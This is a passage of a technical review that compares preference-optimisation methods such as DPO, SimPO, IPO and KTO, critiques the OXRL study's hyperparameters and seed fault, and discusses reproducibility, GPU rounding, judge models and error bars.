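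Finally, the best settings for one method may be poor for another. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each method on three models. DPO and SimPO got the same rate on two of them, but on OLMo-7B DPO's rate was three times SimPO's. Training from a pretrained model also calls for a higher learning rate than training after SFT, so a single shared rate would put one of the two at a disadvantage. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched rates of 0.000006 to 0.00001 for the first case and 0.0000003 to 0.000001 for the second.

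### OXRL's shared code and settings

All 51 methods in OXRL share the same code for loading models, preparing data, running training and saving results. According to Li, two runs with different preference losses are identical to the byte until the program calculates the loss. This removes a common source of error, since separate implementations can differ in dozens of small ways that nobody reports.

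| Item | Setting in OXRL |
|---|---|
| Starting models | Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters |
| Preference data | Pairs of answers generated by the model for GSM8K's 7,473 training problems |
| Optimiser | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 at its peak, for every method |
| Length of training | 3 epochs of 400 micro-batches, 8 prompts per update |
| Weights trained | All weights up to 3 billion parameters; LoRA at 7 billion |
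| β | 0.1 for DPO, SimPO, IPO and KTO |

LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones. The training runs are short, with about 150 weight updates each if each micro-batch holds one prompt, as the settings suggest.

Li starts from Qwen's finished assistants because most developers do the same. This avoids mixing a method's effect with the much larger effect of turning a text predictor into an assistant, but the result then applies to models that someone else has already post-trained.

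The comparison between DPO and IPO is very clean because the two models differ only in their loss. The comparison between SFT and DPO is less clean because SFT trains on GSM8K's own worked solutions, while DPO trains on pairs of the model's own answers. SFT's lead on the 1.5-billion-parameter model (54.4% compared with 49.1%) may therefore come from the solutions rather than the method. Some difference in data is unavoidable, because SFT doesn't use rejected answers. But Li could have separated the two effects by also running SFT on only the preferred answers from the pairs.

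### A β that suits DPO but not SimPO

Li used a β of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5 for SimPO. OXRL's γ is at the bottom of the recommended range, but its β is 20 to 25 times smaller than they recommend.

This doesn't fit Li's statement that a sweep of 20 DPO variants, including SimPO, used each method's published default settings. Li lists no separate values for the sweep, so it may have used a different β from the one in the settings table. But the settings seem to have been the same, because SimPO's average scores on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model were close, at 38.7% in the main comparison and 38.2% in the sweep.

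A small β makes SimPO's target much larger. The loss trains the model until the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by $\gamma/\beta$. The recommended values give a target between 0.2 and 0.75, and OXRL's values give 5. With a difference of 0.5, the tokens of the preferred answer are on average about 1.6 times as probable as those of the rejected one, and with a difference of 5, about 148 times. Since a log-probability can't be higher than zero, reaching a difference of 5 requires the rejected answer's average to fall to −5 or below, a probability of less than 1% per token. In OXRL, the rejected answer is the model's own attempt at a school maths problem, and most of its tokens are ordinary words and numbers that the model also needs for correct answers.

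A small β also changes which pairs have the most influence. Let $d = a(y_w) - a(y_l)$ be the preferred answer's current lead. The strength with which a pair pushes its own lead upwards is the negative slope of the loss:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{SimPO}}}{\partial d} = \beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, this push falls by 95% as $d$ rises from −1 to 2, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. With OXRL's values, the push falls by only 11% over the same range, so training keeps pushing apart pairs that are already well separated. OXRL's smaller $\beta$ also weakens every push, but this should matter little because AdamW rescales its updates by the recent size of the gradients. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) makes a similar point about the uneven effect of $\beta$ and concludes that SimPO's results are highly sensitive to it.

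Other teams have tried widely different β values for SimPO. *Pre-DPO* (2025) kept to the recommended β. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also tried lower values, and *Dr. SoW* (2024) much higher ones.

| Source | SimPO β | Target lead (γ/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (recommended) | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.75 |
| *Pre-DPO* | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.12 to 0.8 |
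| Ahrabian and colleagues | 1.0 to 2.5 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | 0.3 to 3.0 | 0.13 to 6.7 |
| *Dr. SoW* | 10 to 18 | 0.3 |
| OXRL | 0.1 | 5 |

One of these searches included target leads as large as OXRL's, but even its lowest β was three times OXRL's. For DPO, by contrast, a β of 0.1 is common and falls within the range each of these teams searched.

The best β for SimPO may well be below 2.0 in OXRL's setting. Ahrabian and colleagues got their best results at 1.0 to 1.5, and suspect this differs from Meng and colleagues' advice because of the length of the training answers. That is plausible, because SimPO divides β by length, so a smaller β on shorter answers gives each token the same weight. But answers would have to be about a twentieth of the usual length for this to justify a β of 0.1.

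OXRL therefore shows that SimPO with a β of 0.1 does about 10 points worse than DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on these problems. It provides little evidence about how SimPO performs with the settings its designers recommend. The low β can't be harmful everywhere, because SimPO came first on the 7-billion-parameter model with the same value. It's unclear how much a better β would help the smaller model, but one SimPO run at that size takes about 14 minutes on a single GPU, so training with 12 combinations of β and γ would take under three hours and cost less than $10 at Li's estimated price.

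### Equal settings and equal tuning budgets

Li gives two reasons for not tuning each variant: developers often use a method's default settings, and a separate search for each of 20 methods would need a very large number of runs. The first is a good reason to test published defaults, but 0.1 isn't SimPO's default. The second is weaker for models of this size. The 100 runs in the sweep took about 30 GPU-hours. Trying 24 settings for each of the 20 variants would take 480 runs, or about 270 GPU-hours including evaluation, and would roughly double the study's cost of about $705.

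Equal settings have a more basic problem, which is that the same symbol can stand for different things. Besides its different roles in DPO and SimPO, β sets a target in IPO. IPO's loss, in the notation used for DPO, is:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With a β of 0.1, IPO trains the model to give the preferred response a lead of exactly 5 in total log-probability relative to the reference model, and to reduce any lead beyond that. Using a β of 0.1 for all three methods therefore does not give them equivalent settings, because β means something different in IPO than in the other two.

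The alternative is to give every method the same tuning budget. A researcher tries the same number of settings for each method, picks the best on one set of prompts and compares the winners on another. This treats SimPO and DPO fairly even if their best values of β differ by a factor of 20. It takes far more compute, and the researcher still has to choose which range of settings to search for each method. If that range misses a method's best values, the comparison is unfair to that method despite the equal budget.

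Methods with more hyperparameters need more trials to be tuned as thoroughly. *Pre-DPO* reduces the number of trials by searching in two stages. With the learning rate fixed, it tried 7 values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. It then took the best two settings for each method and tried four learning rates with each. This took 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, instead of the 28 and 48 needed to try every combination with the four rates. The two-stage search can miss the best combination, because a β that looks poor at the first learning rate might have been the best at another.

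Extra trials can raise a method's best score by luck alone. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 method-specific settings for SimPO and 5 for DPO, although they combined both with the same choice of learning rates and epochs. If settings made no difference and scores varied only by chance, the best of 24 runs would still beat the best of 5 by about 0.8 standard deviations on average.

They were mainly interested, however, in how the methods perform away from their best settings. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a dataset of safe and unsafe answers and tested it on prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, using a reward model to score the answers. They compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides by answer length. At their best settings, the three methods had almost the same average reward. In direct comparisons, SimPO won 51.1% and DPO 47.5%.

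They then compared each method's runs at the 75th percentile, which are good but not the best. DPO's share of wins against SimPO fell to 44.3%. A small β gave DPO its best results but also made them vary most, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend trying SimPO first, mainly because it is less sensitive to settings and gives shorter answers.

For a developer who can afford only a few runs, this may matter more than the best possible score. If a share $p$ of a method's settings gives a good model, the chance that $k$ random trials include at least one of them is:

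$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a quarter of the settings work for one method and only 5% for another, three random trials have a 58% chance of finding a working setting for the first method and a 14% chance for the second. The two methods might be equally good after an exhaustive search, but few developers could run one. Ahrabian and colleagues' search took about 86,000 GPU-hours, more than 350 times as many as Li's whole study.

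### Seventeen algorithms with the same grid

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave each algorithm the same budget. They chose three settings per algorithm, consulting the algorithms' designers about the choice, and tried three values of each. All models started from 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma already trained on the task. One task was to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards from either a reward model or a fixed formula. The other used Anthropic's dialogues.

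They report more than 3,500 training runs for 17 algorithms. The search they describe accounts for only about 1,400 (17 algorithms, 27 combinations and three pairings of task and reward), and they don't explain the rest. To compare the best models, they had a larger Gemma model choose between each model's answers and those of the SFT model on 200 prompts. Some of the win rates were:

| Algorithm | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's dialogues |
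|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

REINFORCE is an old reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more probable. The version with a baseline first subtracts the expected score from each answer's score. Best-of-N cloning samples several answers and trains the model to imitate the best one. Deep Q-networks learn to estimate how much reward each choice will bring.

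With 200 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, and Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at only 70%. The order of the top three is therefore uncertain, but their lead over deep Q-networks is clear. On the dialogues, IPO did no better than the SFT model it started from, with a win rate of 51% with this judge and 48% with a smaller one, although Spangher and colleagues describe it as one of the consistently best algorithms.

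The equal budget didn't guarantee that every algorithm reached its best performance. Most of the winning runs used the lowest learning rate in the search, so some algorithms might have improved further with a lower one. The settings are also hard to reuse. For DPO, Spangher and colleagues list a β of 0 as the best value for summaries. In the usual DPO loss, a β of 0 would give every pair the same loss whatever the model did, so the model would learn nothing. Their β must therefore mean something else, and copying it into another codebase would produce a useless run.

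### Differences that remain after tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods, testing at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. To make the methods comparable, they trained all of them in the same two stages and added a β to ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, neither of which had one. On AlpacaEval 2, tuning the new β raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 3.5 points with ORPO and 8.3 with ASFT. These two methods had seemed weaker partly because they lacked a setting that could be tuned in the other methods.

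After tuning, most differences between the methods were small. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT had 87.2%. The differences were also mostly small when a model of that size was trained on general chat data.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the methods split into two groups. Pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the difference between the scores of the two answers. Pointwise methods (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) separately raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% and the pointwise methods 13.5% to 17.3%, with margins of about 2 points. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this split gave the largest gap on every measure. The same two groups appeared with Mistral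 7B.

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by how each loss responds when both answers' scores shift by the same amount. A pairwise loss stays the same, so training doesn't push the model to make such shifts. A pointwise loss changes, so the model uses some of its capacity to move all the scores for a prompt up or down, even when it already ranks the answers correctly. This should matter mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and can't learn the difficult pairs with either kind of loss on very hard ones. Their results fit this explanation, though they formed it after seeing them. They also found the same advantage for pairwise losses with two other ways of scoring answers, which makes it less likely that the eight methods fell into this pattern by chance.

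### Optimising a stated goal

A method can work exactly as designed and still score poorly on a benchmark. Sun and colleagues describe alignment as a series of steps. People start with an ideal, such as a helpful and honest assistant, and turn it into a formal goal, such as the preferences of a group of annotators. A method trains the model towards that goal, and benchmarks test the model against the ideal. A poor score may therefore come from the method, from a goal that captured the ideal badly, or from a benchmark that measures something else.

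To isolate the effect of the method, the experiments used one large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, to define the goal. It both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a higher score could only mean that a method had served this goal better. The experiments started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters after SFT. Each model answered 120,000 prompts several times, and for each prompt the answer with the highest reward was labelled preferred and a random one rejected. The experiments used separate sets of 1,024 prompts to choose settings and to run the test.

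The table gives win rates over the SFT model. RPO-bwd is the paper's own method, which learns which answer is better and by how much. The online version trains on fresh samples, as PPO does.

| Method | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| RPO-bwd, online, scored by the judge itself | 78.6% | 85.7% |
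| RPO-bwd, online, scored by a learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

The results for the smaller model are averages of three runs, with margins of 1 to 3 points for DPO, SimPO and KTO, but each result for the larger model comes from a single run. DPO and SimPO are practically tied, and KTO is clearly behind.

The last two rows show that the methods being compared also need the same access to feedback. Online training seems far better than DPO in the fourth row, but there the true judge scored every new answer, while DPO had only the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of pairs. When Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on those same pairs and used it for the online runs, online training did much worse than DPO. The learned model's rewards kept rising while the true judge's rewards fell, so the training was exploiting the learned model's mistakes. The fourth row applies to developers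 with a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies maths answers. The fifth may be closer to the situation of developers who have only a set of human comparisons.

The set-up gave much clearer results than an ordinary benchmark. During training, the average reward rose steadily, while scores on MT-Bench moved up and down with no clear trend. Some of this clarity comes from testing the models on the same goal they were trained for. The results therefore show how well each method trains models toward a goal, but not whether the goal is a good one.

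### Where the studies disagree

The studies differ most on SimPO:

| Study | Model and test | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K accuracy | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, win rate over SFT | 70.5% | 71.6% |
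| Ahrabian and colleagues | Phi-3 Medium, direct comparison | 47.5% | 51.1% |

The three teams that tuned SimPO found it about level with DPO or slightly ahead. Li, who used a single β, found it far behind on this model. The value of β is the most obvious explanation, but the table can't prove it, because Li's model was also the smallest in the table and the only one trained on maths. Spangher and colleagues included neither SimPO nor ORPO, so their results don't help settle the question.

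Results for KTO also differ between studies. Sun and colleagues and Spangher and colleagues both tuned KTO and found it well behind DPO, but Li's KTO model scored 51.2%, slightly ahead of DPO. KTO learns from single answers, so its weakness on general chat would fit Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding about pointwise methods, although they didn't test KTO. The type of task could explain Li's result. An answer to a maths problem is right or wrong on its own, so a label on a single answer may lose little compared with a pair, whereas the quality of a reply to an open question often depends on what else the assistant could have written.

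A third disagreement is over whether DPO is better than PPO. PPO trailed DPO by about 10 points in Spangher and colleagues' study, but *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* argues that DPO may not be the better method. The two studies used the name DPO for different procedures. Spangher and colleagues' version collects new preferences on the model's own answers during training, which removes much of the mismatch that the other study identifies as DPO's main weakness. Their result supports DPO trained this way, but developers with only a fixed set of preference pairs can't rely on it.

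## Making a result repeatable

When two studies disagree about SimPO or PPO, it helps to know whether either team would get its own result a second time. Researchers use the word "reproducible" for three different aims:

- Repeat evaluation: testing the same checkpoint again gives the same score.
- Fresh training: training a new checkpoint with the same recipe gives a similar score.
- Independent replication: another team with different code reaches the same conclusion, such as that SimPO does better than DPO, even if its scores differ.

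A result can meet one of these aims and fail another. A developer might test one checkpoint a hundred times and get 51% each time, then get 49% after retraining the model on the same data in a different order. For someone choosing a training method, independent replication matters most. But when a replication fails, the cause is hard to find unless someone can also repeat the original evaluation.

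### The settings behind a score

Most teams run tests with an evaluation harness, a program that turns each test item into a prompt, collects the model's response and marks it. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is widely used, and it includes the strict and flexible rules that gave Li such different GSM8K scores. A harness saves teams from writing their own code, but it has many options, so two teams using the same one can still get different scores.

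A repeatable result first requires a fixed version of the test. LiveBench's maintainers regularly replace its questions, so a LiveBench score means little without a release date. SOS-Bench takes 200 of its 740 instruction-following items from LiveBench. Feuer and colleagues list the size and metric of every component test, but not its release date.

The prompt includes more than the question. Assistants are designed to receive prompts in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Without these markers, an assistant may continue the question instead of answering it. Many tests also put a few worked examples before the question to show the model how to lay out its answer. Changing the number or choice of examples can therefore change the score even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

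In multiple-choice tests, the harness often calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and picks the highest, instead of having the model write an answer. Suppose that, on a question about Venus's atmosphere, a model gives "carbon dioxide" a log-probability of −2 over two tokens and "nitrogen" −1.5 over one. Under total log-probability, nitrogen wins and the model gets the question wrong. After division by length, carbon dioxide scores −1, nitrogen stays at −1.5, and the model gets it right. Li used a length-adjusted score for two of his general tests and an unadjusted one for a third.

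*OLMES* (2024), an evaluation standard, fixes the format of each question, the worked examples, the way of posing the task and the adjustment for length, so any two scores produced under it are directly comparable. It covers only multiple-choice questions and leaves written answers and step-by-step reasoning to future work. A meta-benchmark for alignment also has to score refusals and worked solutions, so it needs its own rules for written answers and step-by-step reasoning.

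For written answers, the tester also has to fix the decoding method, the maximum response length and the rule for extracting the answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A model that reaches the length limit before giving its answer gets no marks.

Saving the raw responses makes most of these choices less risky, because others can then rescore them or see that a model's responses were repeatedly cut off by a length limit, which they can't do with only a published average.

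### Rounding errors that change answers

Even with all these settings fixed, greedy decoding can give different answers on different computers because of rounding. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format so coarse that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. The order of addition can therefore change a sum, such as that of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added.

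A graphics processor (GPU) adds up long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work and how many prompts they process together (the batch size). The resulting rounding errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, so the model was continuing a different text in each run from that word on.

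To measure the effect, they ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points. FP32 is a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors, AIME'24 is a mathematics competition and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
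|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

With a standard deviation of 9.15, the best and worst of the 12 set-ups must have differed by at least 17 points. The spread is this large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The same model varied by only about 1 point on MATH500. The two DeepSeek models also write very long chains of reasoning, so a single changed token can affect more text. SOS-Bench consists mostly of large tests with short answers, so rounding should change its scores much less.

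Even a one-point variation can matter when two training methods differ by only one or two points. The MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting point for Li's largest models, varied by 0.83 points without any further training.

The simplest remedy is to calculate in FP32, which takes more memory and time. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in FP32. Another remedy is "batch-invariant" code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a version by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. It makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower and gives identical results only on one type of GPU. The paper's own system, ReproFuse, gives identical results across different types of GPU by restricting the arithmetic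 to one standard operation.

Meta-benchmarks rarely need identical output, though. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) lists cases that may need it, such as audit trails and records of individual answers. To rank methods, evaluators only need to know how much a score varies. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several responses to each question where the budget allows, and reporting the mean with error bars. They advise FP32 for anyone who runs greedy decoding only once.

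### Judges that change or disappear

A tester who reaches a model through a company's interface can't control any of this. The company's servers process many customers' requests together, so the batch size depends on how busy the servers are. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making models deterministic, cites experiments by Atil and colleagues that repeated runs at temperature 0, the setting for greedy decoding. In those experiments, accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between runs. When such a model is the judge, its verdicts can change between runs even if every answer stays the same. This may explain some of the changed verdicts in Yorke's reruns.

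Averaging over several runs reduces that problem, but it can't help once the company changes or withdraws the judge. The standard judge for Arena-Hard-Auto was GPT-4-1106-preview, and Feuer and colleagues also used a panel of four other hosted models. All five names refer to fixed versions, which guards against the unannounced updates that can happen when a tester uses a general name for the company's latest version. But if the company withdraws a fixed version, nobody outside the company can run that judge again.

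Losing access to the baseline model matters less than losing access to the judge, because Arena-Hard-Auto needs only the baseline's 500 answers, which anyone can store as text. Old verdicts can be stored too, but evaluating a new model requires new verdicts from a judge that is still available.

Suppose a DPO model scored 13.8 with the old judge, and a team's own method now scores 16 with a new one. The 2.2-point lead might come entirely from the judge, since Yorke moved a score by about 4 points by replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude. For a fair comparison, the team has to have the new judge score the DPO model's original answers too. This is cheap if somebody kept those answers. Feuer and colleagues spent $90 on judging for a comparison of six models.

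A judge with public weights avoids the problem, because anyone can keep a copy. Janiak and colleagues use a Llama judge of this kind, while Petrova and Burden use Claude, whose weights are not public. The best hosted judge may be more accurate than a public one, so a benchmark designer may have to give up some accuracy to get scores that others can repeat in five years.

### The seed that never reached the data

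Training also adds variation, for example through the order in which the model sees the data. Researchers normally control this with a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run. To measure the variation, they run the same recipe with several seeds and compare the scores. Li planned to do this in OXRL with seeds 42, 123 and 456, but the seed had no effect on supervised fine-tuning or on the preference methods that learn from fixed data.

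OXRL trains its models with the machine-learning library PyTorch, whose DistributedSampler shuffles the training data and divides it among the GPUs. The sampler has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and OXRL's code never passed it the run's seed, so every run used the same data order. The models started from finished checkpoints, so the runs also had no random starting weights that could make them differ.

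The fault was visible in the results. DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds, and the other methods also repeated their scores to the second decimal. Li had trained the same model three times, so the standard deviation was zero, which anyone looking only at that figure could have mistaken for remarkable stability. The 40 runs of this kind in the original comparison, across three model sizes, produced only 16 distinct results.

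The sixteenth came from IPO, which scored 34.19% at 0.5 billion parameters with one seed and 34.65% with the other two. Li's explanation doesn't account for this six-question difference, which could be a rounding effect in training or evaluation.

After finding the fault, Li passed the seed to the sampler and retrained all five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each:

| Method | Original GSM8K score | Mean of three new runs |
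|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66% | 54.36% |
| IPO | 52.39% | 52.24% |
| KTO | 51.71% | 51.15% |
| DPO | 51.18% | 49.08% |
| SimPO | 43.44% | 38.67% |

The ranking of the methods stayed the same, which supports Li's main findings at this size. The gaps changed, and DPO's lead over SimPO grew from 7.7 to 10.4 points. All five methods had scored higher in the original runs, so the original data order may have been a good one.

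The evidence at 3 billion parameters is weaker than it looks. Li lists two corrected runs for DPO and one each for SFT, KTO and SimPO, but the seed 42 scores for DPO (16.45%) and SimPO (6.90%) are identical to the originals. At 1.5 billion parameters, none of the 15 new runs matched its method's original score, so these two are probably old runs copied into the new table. If so, Li retrained only SFT, KTO and DPO at 3 billion, and the claim that SimPO falls below its starting model "regardless of seed" rests on a single run from before the fix.

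Li reports no new runs at 0.5 or 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter models matter most, because they produced the result that SimPO comes first at a larger scale. Each method's score at that size comes from one data order. Retraining all five with a new seed would take about 30 GPU-hours and cost about $90 at Li's price.

Correcting the sampler may not be enough for those models. They use LoRA, which normally gives some of its added weights random starting values. Two seeds should therefore have produced different models even with the same data order, but Li reports identical scores, so the seed apparently didn't control the starting weights either.

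The sweep of 20 DPO variants is even harder to interpret. Li reports that for 12 variants, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler. But GSM8K scores varied between seeds for all 20 variants, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Either the seeds produced identical models and the variation came from the evaluation, or the seed affected training in a way that the final loss doesn't show. Comparing the weights in the saved checkpoints would settle this.

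Two short tests would have caught the original fault. One checks that runs with different seeds process the data in different orders, and the other checks that runs with the same seed process it in the same order. Logging the first hundred item numbers is enough for both. A developer who checked only that runs were repeatable would have missed the fault, because OXRL's runs passed that test.

Exact repetition is still useful for finding errors, but it slows training in which the model writes new answers. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide to an open-source library for reinforcement learning, puts the typical loss of speed at 10–30%, and more when a reward model has to be deterministic too. The guide recommends full determinism only for debugging, testing and research. The setting doesn't work for agents that take several turns, so their developers have to rely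 on repeated runs.

### The same recipe in other hands

Feuer and colleagues ran a partial test of whether another team's training gives the same result. They couldn't find published checkpoints for every recipe in their study, so they trained some models themselves with a program called Axolotl. As a check, they compared several of their SFT models with ones that other teams had trained on the same datasets. These are the average scores on LiveBench:

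| SFT dataset | Feuer and colleagues' model | Other teams' models |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 | 21.9 | 23.3 and 24.3 |
| WizardLM | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| UltraChat | 18.5 | 14.1 |

They describe the results as "quite similar". That is fair for WizardLM but not for UltraChat, where their own model scored 43.6 on instruction following and the other team's scored 31.4. In their comparison of preference methods, the six UltraChat models differed by at most 4.3 points on instruction following. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, who trained the SFT model may have mattered more than which preference method came next. The teams could have used different training settings, versions of the data or chat templates, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which was responsible.

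Replication also requires knowing exactly how a method is defined. Li's paper classifies RDPO as using an "alternative divergence", a different way of measuring drift from the reference model. oxRL's package description, *An Claude-friendly framework for any post-training*, describes R-DPO as penalising length and lists RobustDPO separately. A team that knew only the name could easily implement the wrong loss. Publishing the formula next to the code prevents this.

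### What SOS-Bench and OXRL released

| | SOS-Bench | OXRL |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Public repository | Public repository and installable package |
| Training settings | Published for the team's own models; sometimes unavailable for other teams' checkpoints | Published for the main comparison; example files for 18 algorithms |
| Checkpoints | Some already public; the rest promised for after peer review | Not included in Li's list of released material |
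| Results | Complete results promised in the repository | Raw outputs promised, but absent from the published project layout |

SOS-Bench is the easier of the two to repeat because it tests finished checkpoints, many of which other people can download. However, its paper gives conflicting values for two scores. The safety score of the UltraChat model trained with DPO has two published values, and the higher one, 48.5, is also IPO's score, so it may be a copying error. The SFT model's Arena-Hard-Auto score is 9.2 in one table and 4.36 in another, so DPO's gain on that benchmark is either 4.6 or 9.4 points. The individual item scores and judge verdicts would show which figures are right.

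OXRL's code is easy to install but harder to match to the paper. PyPI's *recent updates for oxrl* (2026), a feed from the main public Python package repository, shows six releases between 24 February and 4 March 2026. The last, version 1.7.2, came out before the paper and was still the newest in October. Its description contains nothing about the seed fault, so users have to read the code to find out whether they have the corrected sampler.

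The oxRL repository has changed since then. Its project page describes a one-line training command that the package's description doesn't mention, so installing the package and downloading the repository may give two different programs. PyPI publishes a checksum, so users can confirm they have the same package file, but it has no record linking that file to a particular version of the source code.

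The collection lists 51 algorithms, but two of them, RLHF and RLAIF, are other names for SGRPO, so only 49 are distinct. None of this invalidates Li's results, but a team that wanted to repeat the study would first have to ask him which version of the code he used.

### A checklist for a new meta-benchmark

Designers can meet most of these requirements at little cost if they start before the first run:

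- Give a version or release date for every component test, and archive a copy where the licence allows it.
- Publish the full text of the prompts, including the chat template and worked examples.
- Record the decoding method, response limit, number format, software versions, GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size.
- Publish the extraction code, and report the score under each reasonable rule if the rules disagree.
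- Save every response and the mark it received.
- Evaluate one checkpoint several times, on more than one type of GPU if possible, and publish the spread.
- Use a judge with public weights, or name the exact hosted version and keep the answers so that a later judge can score them again.
- Check that a new seed changes the order of the training data and any random starting weights, and that the same seed repeats them.
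- Release the checkpoints, with the loss formula and a settings file for each run.
- Mark the version of the code that produced the published results, and keep it available after later changes.
- Keep a public list of known faults, with the results each one affects and the runs that someone has since repeated.

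## Telling a real difference from noise

Even a reproducible recipe gives a different score with each new seed. In OXRL's corrected runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, KTO beat DPO on GSM8K by 3.8 points with seed 123 and by 0.7 points with seed 456. A researcher who trained each method only once could have reported either figure. Researchers need to know how large the differences caused by the seed alone usually are before they call one method better than another.

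### Two sources of error

Part of the error comes from the test, because a benchmark has a limited number of items and a different set of equally hard items would give a slightly different score. The rest comes from training, because the same recipe produces some models that really are better than others.

Suppose a researcher trains $k$ models with each of two methods and tests them all on the same $n$ items. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a result. For the difference between the two methods' average scores, its square is roughly:

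$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{2\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\omega^2}{n}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of accuracy among models trained with the same recipe, and $\omega$ is the standard deviation across items of the difference between the two methods' scores. *A Tale of Two Variances*, a 2026 paper on Bayesian deep learning, splits variance in a similar way to show when a single training run is unreliable.

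Adding items shrinks only the term that contains $n$. If $\tau$ is 2 points and $\omega$ is 44 points, both plausible for GSM8K, one run per method on 1,319 items gives a standard error of 3.1 points. A test 100 times as long would reduce it only to 2.8 points. Training five models per method and keeping the original test would reduce it to 1.8.

SOS-Bench has many items but only one checkpoint for each preference method. With 129,090 items, IPO's 0.6-point lead over the SFT model on safety is just large enough to count as a real difference between those two checkpoints. But another IPO run might score a point lower, and adding more safety questions would not reveal that.

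### Standard errors on 1,319 items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model scores 50% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the standard error of its score is 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.7 points, either way.

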